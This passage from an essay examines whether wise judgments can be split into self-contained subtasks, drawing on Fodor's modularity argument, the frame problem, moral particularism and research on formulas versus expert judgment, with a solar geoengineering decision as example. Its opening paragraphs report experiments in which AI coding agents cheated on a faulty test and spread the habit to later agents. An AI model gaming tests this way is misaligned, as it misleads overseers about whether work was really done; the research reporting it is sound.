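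In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty file. When they continued the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. So the isolation that Ought had used to get everything into writing also seems to limit the spread of bad habits, although it withholds useful context too.

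Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave this way. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. Cheating differs from an honest mistake, so the percentages may not apply to a mistaken assumption about, for example, the length of a cooling programme. But an assumption can spread in the same way when one analyst's accepted report becomes the starting point for the next. Agents that read each other's work therefore do not make independent errors, and treating those errors as independent will make a large system look much safer than it is.

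### Judgments that nobody can check

The puzzle, the proof and even the faulty programming test gave the models a definite standard to meet. Models working on an open-ended question, such as whether to permit solar geoengineering, have no such standard. Even good advice on such a question might take a long time to have any effect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI's potential to transform society seriously, but they expect the pace of that change to depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on progress in AI's abilities.

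People disagree about how far the success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a post that Mowshowitz reprints that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Most of wise judgment can't be definitely tested. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding.

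Success at checkable tasks could modestly improve judgments that cannot be checked, because a large decision contains many checkable parts. A tool that finds every arithmetical mistake in a cost estimate removes some causes of large errors, even if it weighs farmers' interests badly. This supports the weak thesis, in which people combine the results. Such checking does not help with omissions, since every sentence in an incomplete case could be true.

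A more ambitious hope is that the skill itself transfers. To find a long proof, a model has to abandon failing approaches and choose among directions before anyone can tell which will work. Claude's suggestion about the chain of constructions was a choice of this kind, and similar abilities would help anyone thinking about a treaty. But in mathematics it eventually becomes clear which choices were good, and a model can learn from that. The geoengineering body might wait fifty years to learn how its decision turned out, and it would never see what the alternative would have led to.

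This also makes the transfer hard to measure. People who find a model's advice on the treaty wise may be responding to good judgment or to fluent writing. Training on their approval would not separate the two, and a model could learn to satisfy a faulty judge much as Vaid's agents satisfied a faulty test. So the mathematical results are some reason to expect better open-ended judgment from the same models, but a much stronger reason to expect more mathematics.

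### Who designs the split now

Ought's developer split questions by hand largely because the model handled long texts poorly. This reason becomes weaker as models improve, as Kim and colleagues' results also suggest. But capable models still split their work, and they increasingly decide for themselves how to do it.

In August 2026, Anthropic employees asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but improved a related bound. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a task. Anthropic says that Claude then offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. The same month, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.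 Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

These cases partly answer Harth's objection that choosing a good split may be about as hard as solving the problem, since a model capable enough to solve hard problems can sometimes choose the split as well. But this answer also weakens the decomposition thesis, because a system that decides what to ask 60 subagents, reads their replies and decides what to ask next is an agent by the definition used here, even if each subagent works like a bounded tool.

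Splits designed by people still have an advantage that does not depend on the model's weaknesses. When each step has a narrow purpose, people can limit what the model sees and inspect what it does, as Meyerson and colleagues point out. Ought had valued splitting for the same reason. A body that insists on bounded tools might therefore accept somewhat worse answers in exchange for steps its delegates can examine.

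That choice would be easier if someone could measure how much worse the answers were. In mathematics, people can detect a bad split because the pieces fail to prove the theorem. No similar test would show that a model's list of questions about solar geoengineering had left out the farmers.

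## Judgments in which any fact may matter

Someone writing a list of questions about solar geoengineering must decide what matters before anyone answers them, and can easily leave out farmers. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any fact a person knows may turn out to bear on what that person should believe. On this view, called holism about relevance, nobody can fix what matters to a judgment before making it, so any list of questions may omit something important. If wise judgment works this way, some self-contained subtasks will go wrong however capable the workers are.

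### Fodor's argument

Fodor wanted to know how much of the mind consists of modules, specialized systems that work largely on their own. For him, the most important feature of a module is that it is "informationally encapsulated", meaning that while it works, it can use only its input and the information it already contains. Vision seems to be at least partly encapsulated. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them.

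A worker on a self-contained subtask is in a similar position, since all she knows about the case is what is on her page.

Fodor thought that perception and language are modular but that forming beliefs is not. He compared forming beliefs to testing scientific theories, which has two features he considered incompatible with encapsulation. It is "isotropic", meaning that any fact may be relevant to any other. For example, nineteenth-century estimates of how long the sun could have been burning seemed to leave too little time for evolution, so physics bore on biology. It is also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs. Suppose six reports on a cooling trial each include a measurement that doesn't fit the climate model, and each explains it by a different accident, such as a faulty sensor or an unusual storm.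 Each explanation is reasonable alone, but someone who reads all six may suspect that the model is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. The mind's central systems form beliefs.
2. Forming beliefs is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An encapsulated system cannot carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
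5. So the central systems are not modules.

Fodor thought this was very bad news for psychology. He wrote that science makes progress when it can isolate simple subsystems that behave roughly the same alone as they do within the larger system. People who split a question into parts need something similar, because the answer to each part, worked out alone, has to be the one they would have wanted if they had considered the whole case.

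### Saying in advance what can be ignored

Fodor connected his argument with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969 while trying to represent actions in formal logic. Suppose a program has two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program can't conclude that the object is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. The programmer can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* such rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules.

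According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved this technical problem by formalizing the assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Philosophers took up the broader question of how anyone knows what to reconsider. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it should update its belief about where the cup is, but not about the room's temperature. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot should also update its belief about where the spoon is. It could check everything it believes after every movement, but a robot that knew as much as a person would never finish. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a bomb going off beside a robot that was still listing the implications it could ignore.

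Which facts are relevant, and so worth considering, depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed. Fodor called the problem of deciding how much to consider "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Anyone who writes a brief for an analyst has the same problem, because she has to decide which facts the analyst doesn't need.

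### Reasons that change sides

Ethics has its own versions of holism. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore used the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and mere awareness has little value too, but a person's enjoyment of a beautiful object is very valuable. Someone who valued the parts separately and added the results would get the wrong value for the whole.

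Moore believed that each part keeps its own value in every whole. Jonathan Dancy disagrees. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that good moral thinking doesn't depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a feature may count in favour of one act, count against another and make no difference to a third. If an act is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it in protest against a law that interferes in private life.

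Dancy's claim is stronger than the familiar one that some reasons outweigh others. Suppose you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red to you, that is a reason to believe it is blue, not a weak reason to believe it is red that is outweighed by your knowledge of the drug. An assistant who reported only that the object looked red would be telling the truth, but you would draw the wrong conclusion unless you also knew about the drug.

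Dancy thinks experience still helps, because a good judge has learned the range of differences that a feature such as cruelty can make. He compares this to knowing the word "and", which competent speakers use in many ways that no single definition covers. This knowledge, like Aristotle's perception of particular cases, is hard to write into a brief.

### Who can stop the flights

Suppose a forecaster tells the body deciding on solar geoengineering that the proposed programme would cool the planet by 1 °C, and that a smaller version would cool it by 0.5 °C. If the body controls the flights and can end them gradually, the extra cooling seems to favour the larger programme. But suppose one state owns all the airfields and could stop the flights overnight. If it did, the warming that the programme had masked would return quickly, so a larger programme would let that state threaten more damage.

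A simple model with invented numbers shows how the same forecast can change sides. Let *c* be the cooling in degrees and *q* the chance that somebody stops the flights suddenly. Assume that the programme does *c* units of good if the flights continue and 2*c*² units of harm if they stop suddenly, because damage rises faster than temperature. The expected value is then

(1 − *q*)*c* − 2*qc*²

| Chance of a sudden stop | Value of 0.5 °C of cooling | Value of 1 °C of cooling |
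|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.50 |

At 10%, more cooling makes the programme better. At 50%, it makes the programme worse.

The forecaster did her job correctly in both cases without needing to know who owned the airfields. The example shows that somebody has to see the forecast and the ownership of the airfields together, not that forecasting the cooling is a bad subtask. There is also the risk Harth described, that the forecaster left out something nobody had asked about, such as how fast the warming would return after a sudden stop.

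### Knowledge in one head

In a comment under John Wentworth's post about Ought's experiments, an engineer described how often this happens in ordinary technical work. At his last job, he regularly sketched algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what users needed. He wasn't very good at any of these tasks. But the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared once somebody realized that users needed something slightly different. He concluded that such design is very hard unless one person has a great deal of the relevant knowledge.

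A laser specialist given only the laser problem would look for a better laser. She might find one, and nobody would learn that a few lines of code would have been enough.

The engineer agreed that ten people can design a better product than any one of them could, so his account doesn't quite support the idea that one person must know everything. In his experience, though, they had to explain things to each other constantly and ended up with heavily overlapping knowledge of the project. He thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. His account is personal experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it is some evidence that teams can share judgment if their members talk enough, and that small, isolated contributions don't work.

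### The argument against self-contained subtasks

Fodor's argument was about minds. A version about splitting questions could go as follows:

1. Judging a hard question well requires using whatever facts turn out to matter and weighing them together.
2. Nobody can reliably say in advance which facts those will be.
3. A worker on a self-contained subtask sees only the facts that somebody chose in advance.
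4. So a system made up entirely of such workers can't reliably judge hard questions well.

Philosophers and psychologists have given replies that bear on each premise, and on whether the conclusion follows from them.

**Whether good judgment has to be so comprehensive.** In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers argues that Fodor made the mind seem more mysterious than it is by comparing it with science. Science is public, uses written records and changes over months or centuries, while a person usually thinks alone for seconds or minutes. Dietrich and Fields object that Fodor's thesis relies on a notion of ideal rationality. Real people often overlook things. A tree of limited workers does not have to match an ideal reasoner, because the loss from splitting a judgment is serious only when one capable judge would have avoided the error.

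This lowers the standard, but Carruthers's contrast is less helpful for a decision about the planet's climate. The body making that decision would deliberate in public, with written records, for years, so its work would resemble science much more than a person's private thinking. But each scientist knows only a small part of science. If science as a whole can connect the sun's age with evolution, a group can sometimes be sensitive to facts that most of its members have never heard of.

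**Whether principles show in advance what matters.** Many philosophers accept that some reasons count for an act in one situation and against it in another, but deny that all reasons do. McNaughton and Rawling note that cold weather is usually a reason to wear a coat, but may be a reason not to if you want to impress your hosts in Moscow in midwinter. Undeserved harm, by contrast, seems to count against any act that would inflict it. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons. An act's illegality, for instance, may matter only because of something more basic, such as the harm that breaking the law would do.

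Crisp's point fits the model of the flights, in which harm always counts against the programme and only the cooling can count either for or against it. But the point supports moral principles more than it supports self-contained subtasks. Forecasters report degrees, costs and dates, which are not ultimate reasons. Somebody has to know the rest of the case to work out how much harm or benefit they represent.

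Principles are more useful for writing the list of questions. If undeserved harm always counts against an act, the body can always ask who would suffer it, and that question would probably have led to the farmers. But these principles don't determine the verdict. W. D. Ross thought that certain duties, such as keeping promises, always count, though other duties may outweigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* notes that he didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person should do overall.

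**Whether rules of thumb are enough.** People act without checking everything they know. In Carruthers's example, someone who hears that buffaloes are dangerous can test the claim by searching their memory only for beliefs about buffaloes and about harmless things. Similarly, when people interpret what someone says, they may try the most obvious meaning first and stop at the first one that is informative enough.

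Fodor replied that such rules assume somebody has drawn a sensible boundary around what to search. Experience provides that boundary in familiar situations, as do the rules of the game in chess or the Towers of Hanoi. A first deployment of solar geoengineering has no such boundary. A search for documents about cooling and rainfall would probably miss the lease for an airfield, even if the lease mattered to the decision.

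The premises imply that no single worker with limited information can judge the question. A group of them still might, since a group may have abilities that none of its members has. Carruthers and the anthropologist Dan Sperber have both defended "massive modularity", the hypothesis that the mind consists largely or entirely of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. If the hypothesis is true, every wise person's mind is already a collection of limited parts, though Sperber called his own proposal extremist in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001).

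Fodor objected that something has to send each piece of information to the right module, and that whatever does this can't itself be specialized. The psychologist Clark Barrett answered that no sender is necessary, because the modules could put their results in a shared space where each one picks up whatever fits it, much as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. *The Frame Problem* describes a related proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, in which many specialized processes assess relevance in parallel and a shared workspace combines what they contribute.

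These proposals suggest that the body could show every new finding to every analyst and ask whether it changes anything, instead of deciding which analyst needs the lease. The forecaster might then see the lease and add the rate at which the warming would return. But her task would no longer be self-contained, and agents that read each other's work can lose their independence, as the cheating in Vaid's experiments showed.

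Massive modularity is also far from established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few compelling general arguments for it. Carruthers defends it partly by weakening the definition of a module. Fodor's modules can't use any outside information while they work, but Carruthers's can use some of it, though not all. An analyst who may ask for more documents is a module in Carruthers's sense but not in Fodor's. So even if the mind is massively modular, its parts may exchange far more information than analysts who each return one report.

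**Whether repeated questions let relevance emerge.** An analyst does not have to receive every relevant fact at the start if she can ask for more. The people running the tree can read the first answers, notice a gap and send out new questions. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and relevance*, gives a definition of relevance that helps to show when this works. Let C(*X*) be the conclusions that somebody can draw from the information *X*. New information *F* is relevant to what they already know, *K*, when

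C(*F* ∪ *K*) ≠ C(*F*) ∪ C(*K*)

In words, *F* is relevant if considering it together with *K* leads to conclusions that nobody would reach by considering each separately and then pooling the results. For instance, *F* might be that one state owns every airfield, and *K* that any state that can stop the flights on its own could threaten its rivals with sudden warming. An analyst who knows only *F* sees no threat, and one who knows only *K* doesn't know that any state is in this position. If they report only their conclusions, the delegates may never hear of the danger.

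Another round of questions helps only if somebody brings the two facts together. Copies of a language model could do some of this by checking every pair of facts. A file of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs, and each would take one short request. But the threat might depend on three facts, such as the size of the cooling, the ownership of the airfields and an old border dispute. The same file contains about 166 million sets of three, and the number rises steeply for larger sets. The model would also find many connections that hardly matter, and somebody would have to choose among them with the whole decision in mind.

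People usually rely on a coordinator who reads the answers and sees which ones belong together. This may work very well, but the coordinator then does much of the judging, and her task is not self-contained.

### Long documents and search tools

Search tools let a worker look up anything without reading everything, but the worker still has to know what to look for. Fodor's critics were right that a system can have access to all its information and still work quickly. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. *The Frame Problem* points out that this doesn't explain how anyone would realize that bananas and mandolins were relevant. More recent tools can find passages with similar meanings even if they use different words, but a lease and a temperature forecast aren't similar in meaning and are connected only through a threat that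 nobody has yet described.

Language models reduce the problem in a different way, because even a model given a single page can draw on what it learned in training about law, weather and diplomacy. A model that forecasts the effects of a cooling programme may therefore identify who can stop the flights as a relevant question without being asked. It is much less encapsulated than Fodor's modules with respect to general knowledge, but it still lacks facts about this case, such as who owns the airfields, unless they are on the page or it can look them up.

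The body could instead give one model the entire file, including both the forecast and the lease. The model could still miss what matters, just as the judges in Ought's film-review experiment sometimes missed a gap in an argument they could see. If it did notice, that would not be a counterexample to Fodor's view that judgment needs access to everything, because the body would have provided that access by no longer splitting the question.

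Such a model could still be a bounded tool, because it could answer one request and stop. Fodor's argument is about limits on information, not whether a system has its own goals. So the body could have one system consider the whole case without using agents. But it would lose the main advantage of small steps, because the delegates could not inspect piece by piece how the model integrated the file.

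A compromise is to have the model that reads everything list possible connections instead of giving a verdict. It might report that the lease on page 2,140 changes what the forecast on page 60 means, and explain why. A delegate could check that claim in a few minutes, although she might never have found the connection herself. She still could not tell from the list which connections the model had missed.

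## Combining separate assessments into one verdict

The third premise is that the analysts' answers, if each is good, can be combined into a decision without serious loss. Psychologists have been comparing simple formulas with experienced judges who consider the whole file since at least the 1940s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. One might expect the judges to do better, since any fact may change what another one means.

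### Formulas and experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of expert and formula predictions in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In a typical study, an expert and a formula both used a file of test scores and ratings to predict an outcome that researchers could later measure, such as a student's grades. The expert thinks about the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an overall impression. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this method "clinical", even when no patient is involved. Mechanical combination instead merges separate assessments by a fixed rule or formula.

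*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts often did equally well but were rarely much better.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues did the same for hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They left out comparisons in which the formula had information the expert lacked, and in many cases the expert had more. The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with later outcomes.

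| Outcome | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, weights reused on new people | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| University grades | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic success | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The middle column is the stricter test, because weights fitted to one group of people partly reflect chance features of that group and predict less well for the next. There, the formula keeps a clear lead for job performance but not for advancement. The training figures come from only two samples. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015), which covered 39 studies where expert assessors combined the evidence themselves, still found their recommendations useful.

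### Why crude formulas work

Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formulas' advantage over human judges mostly doesn't depend on finding exactly the right weights. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated at only .19 with the ratings that the teaching staff later gave them, though just 23 students had comparable ratings. A formula based on an entrance exam, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38 with carefully fitted weights. The same three measures reached .48 when they were converted to a common statistical scale and weighted equally.

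Dawes and a colleague then tried random weights, fixing only the direction of each one, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. Across five data sets, these formulas on average predicted at least as well as the human judges.

Stranger still, a formula can beat the expert it imitates. Researchers fit weights to an expert's past judgments, then let the formula judge new cases in her place. The formula usually does better because it applies her policy the same way every time, whereas she gives an applicant's interview more weight on one day than on another. The lens model, which Kuncel and colleagues use to explain their results, separates the sources of a judge's accuracy, *r*:

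*r* = *G* · *Rₑ* · *Rₛ* + *C* · √(1 − *Rₑ*²) · √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

Here *Rₑ* is how well the best formula predicts the outcome, *G* is how closely the judge's usual weights agree with that formula's, and *Rₛ* is how consistently she applies them. *C* measures whether her departures from her usual weights capture anything the best formula misses. With the invented values *Rₑ* = .5, *G* = .8, *Rₛ* = .7 and *C* = 0, her accuracy is .28. A formula that applied her weights with perfect consistency would reach .40. To match it without becoming more consistent, she would need a *C* of about .19, but Kuncel and colleagues report that *C* is typically zero or very small.

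Experts still do much of the work when a formula combines their assessments. In a study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the recorded features did. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. This favours the third premise, since the doctors lost information when they combined their observations, which is the step people tend to consider the wisest.

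For adding to work, increasing any one attribute must either always raise the overall value or always lower it, whatever the values of the others. Dawes calls this condition conditional monotonicity. It doesn't matter much if attributes also strengthen or weaken one another's effects. In one experiment the true value of a shape was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* were its size, eccentricity and greyness, and a plain sum of the three correlated with that value at .97.

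The condition fails for the cooling programme that one state could stop overnight, because extra cooling changes from a benefit to a danger. Kuncel and colleagues write that nobody has observed such a reversal in hiring research, which is reassuring about hiring. For solar geoengineering, someone who knows about both the cooling and the airfields would first have to replace "amount of cooling" with an attribute for which more is always better or always worse.

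### A bullet for the Denver police

Most of this research is about predicting how people will turn out, but Dawes also describes a public decision. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they said were more likely to stop an attacker from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the bullets caused worse injuries. Each side brought ballistics experts to argue for or against a particular bullet.

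The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman split the question between the policymakers and ballistics experts. The policymakers said a bullet should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and not endanger bystanders. The experts then rated many bullets on these three points without having to say which mattered most. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They calculated that the best choice was a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the existing one, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

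Here the decomposition thesis held in a real dispute about values, and combining the assessments produced an answer that the arguing experts had missed. The case was also favourable, because experts could measure all the bullets, the options were already available, and one of them beat the existing bullet on every point that anybody cared about. Dawes gives no figures on later injuries, so the evidence of success is that the parties agreed and the ratings were good.

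### Delaying the overall impression

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had used a similar idea in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted performance poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, such as punctuality and sociability, and the average of the scores predicted performance better. An interviewer's intuitive rating was also useful if given after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

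Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), turned this into a procedure for boards and executives, the Mediating Assessments Protocol. For a company that is thinking of buying another, it works as follows:

1. The board chooses a handful of assessments in advance, such as the likely savings and the quality of the other firm's managers.
2. Staff investigate each one and end each chapter of their report with a rating. The rating states how strongly that chapter's evidence favours the purchase, leaving aside how much the topic matters.
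3. As far as possible, the people rating one topic do not know the ratings on the others.
4. The board goes through the chapters in order. Members consider each rating alone, then together, and accept or change it. Nobody comments yet on the purchase as a whole.
5. The board looks at all the ratings side by side, discusses the whole decision and votes.

A deal-breaker, such as evidence of accounting fraud, ends the process at any point. The NZ Herald quoted Kahneman telling an interviewer that an essential purpose of the process was "basically to delay intuition". People form an impression early and then read later evidence as confirming it. Independent ratings also limit the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of similar effects in language models.

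Lovallo and his co-authors advise against giving the assessments explicit weights, partly because executives dislike it and partly because fixed weights cannot account for interactions among the criteria. Their protocol therefore separates the assessments but has people combine them, which fits the weak thesis but not the strong one. The protocol could still fail in the airfields case. Staff writing the chapter on cooling would have to rate how strongly it favours permission, and they could not do that sensibly without the chapter on who controls the flights. The delegates could notice this problem in the final discussion, although by then the rating may seem settled.

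A venture capital firm that adopted the method reported that it saved time and improved several investment decisions. In 2019 Lovallo and his co-authors wrote that measuring its effects would take years, and nobody seems to have published a direct test since.

### Tests of separate rating

*Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) tested part of the idea by comparing evaluators who rated every attribute of a few applicants with evaluators who rated one attribute of many. A fixed rule combined the ratings in both cases. Evaluators who rated one attribute across many applicants had a more accurate sense of the scale. Those who rated whole applicants worked more efficiently, perhaps because they could skim the rest of an application that had clearly failed. The effect on bias was mixed.

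The body deciding on solar geoengineering would get little of that first advantage, because it has only one programme to assess and no pool of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues also chose tasks that divide easily. They note that reviewers of scientific papers usually have to read the whole paper.

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, which gives researchers an inexpensive way to study the same question. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 such judges. Pairs of judges agreed 77.1% of the time about which of two answers was better overall, and 93.7% of the time about 20 specific attributes. But those 20 were attributes that each judge already rated consistently. When the judges read each item only once and rated all 87 attributes, they agreed 76.5% of the time, no better than for overall preference. Splitting a judgment therefore doesn't make it reliable unless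 a judge can assess each part consistently, and even judges that agree may all be wrong.

Separate rating also makes omissions harder to see, as Ought's film-review experiment had already shown. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that when an answer needs to be complete, judges who read all of it with a detailed checklist do better than judges who check one criterion at a time. *Thomson* (2026) finds that replacing one overall score with separate scores for different kinds of failure was the most valuable choice in designing a judge, but warns that a fixed list of criteria cannot capture what a specific question requires.

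### Splitting an estimate

People can also split the estimate of a single number into steps. To estimate the yearly cost of a cooling programme, an analyst might multiply the tonnes of particles needed each year by the cost of lifting a tonne. In 1988 Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people estimated unfamiliar quantities more accurately when they received a worked-out series of steps like this.

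In a 1994 paper, MacGregor and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and ran experiments with 280 people. They found that splitting an estimate into parts helped with very large and uncertain numbers but often made estimates of other numbers worse.

Splitting an estimate into parts is most useful where people know the parts much better than the whole. If an analyst multiplies three independent guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3). That is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 10, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of 1.5. The guesses may also share a bias. If all three are double the true value, the product is eight times the true value. An expert who has costed many similar programmes may therefore do better to trust her direct estimate.

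### Two sets of weights and two verdicts

Unlike these estimates and predictions, the delegates' main question has no right answer to compare with, as a small example with invented scores shows. The delegates rate two options on four attributes from 0 to 10, with 10 the best, and consider two sets of weights.

| Attribute | Permit | Refuse | Heat-first weights | Freedom-first weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
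| Protection from extreme heat | 9 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Safety of regional rainfall | 4 | 7 | 20% | 20% |
| Peace between states | 4 | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| Freedom of later generations to stop | 2 | 8 | 10% | 35% |

Permission scores 6.3 and refusal 4.4 with the heat-first weights, but permission scores about 4.6 and refusal 5.9 with the freedom-first weights. Both sets of weights are defensible. A delegate whose country already has deadly summers might choose the first, and one who thinks it wrong to bind people not yet born might choose the second. The two delegates can agree on every score in the table and still reach opposite verdicts.

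This seems to contradict Dawes's finding that weights hardly matter. The difference is in how the attributes vary together. Good students tend to be good at several things, so almost any weights put them near the top. Dawes notes that the result holds as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated. If *X* and *Y* are two standardized scores with correlation *ρ*, the correlation between *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* is

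(4 + 5*ρ*) / (5 + 4*ρ*)

The correlation between the two weighted scores is .80 when *ρ* is zero, .50 when *ρ* is −.5, and zero when *ρ* is −.8, where the two sets of weights give unrelated rankings. Hard political decisions often involve a negative *ρ*, because people would rarely dispute an option that was best in every respect.

Equal weights are not neutral, because the verdict still depends on how the attributes are divided. With equal weights over the four attributes, refusal scores 5.75 and permission 4.75. But if extreme heat were split into deaths and lost harvests, each with the same scores as before, permission would score 5.6 and refusal 5.0, even though the facts are the same.

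### Values without a common scale

A weight of 50% also means nothing until somebody decides how much protection from heat is worth a given amount of freedom for later generations. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, doubt that such an equivalence always exists. In one argument, a delegate thinks neither permission nor refusal is better. If she thought the two exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it. Yet if she heard that the programme would cost slightly less than expected, she would probably still not think permission better. So she did not think the options equal. A weighted total cannot represent her view, because two totals are either equal or one is higher.

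The usual reply is that the body has to vote, and that any vote trades one value against the other even if the delegates don't admit it. Dawes considered formulas ethically better than intuition for important social decisions, and a formula at least makes the trade visible. But it can't show that the trade was right, and the evidence for formulas in hiring was that their predictions came true.

Dawes went beyond that evidence and recommended simple formulas even for goals that nobody can measure, such as whether a student will eventually have a fulfilling career, provided people know which attributes help. He complained that critics always supposed experts would beat the formulas on some other outcome or over a longer period, but had produced no example in 25 years. His complaint is fair for predictions, but it has less force where people disagree about the goal itself, because no later observation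 would show which weights were correct.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself described the best-known exception. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the 90% estimate, but the formula can't account for the injury because broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them.

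The discovery that one state owns every airfield could be such a fact. A first deployment probably has more such facts than a familiar decision does, because people have no earlier cases from which to learn what belongs in the formula.

But people often see broken legs where there are none. Imagine a formula that gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert who may overrule it. She correctly overrules it in two cases with a real broken leg. She also overrules it in ten others that strike her as special, although the formula was right in eight of them. The first two changes add two correct answers, but the other ten add two and lose eight, so she ends with 76. Kuncel and colleagues report a similar pattern among real assessors, whose reasons for weighting one candidate's file differently are usually mistaken. They suggest starting from the formula's result, allowing only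 limited adjustments, and recording the reason for each one.

However, counting cases may be the wrong test for wise judgment, which is about avoiding large errors. If missing one of the broken-leg cases would have led to a catastrophe, an expert who catches it may be worth having even if they also make several ordinary mistakes. But a mistaken exception can be a catastrophe too, for example if delegates approve a programme with little scrutiny because this crisis feels unlike all others.

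Consistency matters even when the body decides only once. Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued in *Noise* (2021) that people should treat a unique decision as a repeated one that happens only once. The delegates might have voted differently after a cooler summer or with the chapters in another order, and that inconsistency is a defect even if nobody sees the other vote. Independent ratings and a late discussion can reduce the inconsistency without a formula.

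### How far a rule can go

A rule without weights can do some of the combining. It removes every option that another option matches or beats on each attribute and clearly beats on at least one. In Denver this left only eight bullets worth considering. The geoengineering body could discard a badly designed programme in the same way, as long as somebody had thought of the better one. A rule with weights can also make recurring kinds of prediction with known outcomes, such as whether a type of aircraft will be ready on time. For these predictions, the evidence favours the rule over an expert's impression, and a bounded tool could easily apply it.

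The delegates can use a rule to find out what their disagreement about the final verdict depends on. With the scores in the example, if the other three attributes share the remaining weight equally, permission wins whenever protection from heat gets more than about 34% of the total. The delegates no longer have to argue about everything at once, but they still have to decide whether heat deserves that much weight, whether the four attributes are the right ones, and whether the file contains a "broken leg", an unusual fact that should override the rule.

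## How societies divide their thinking

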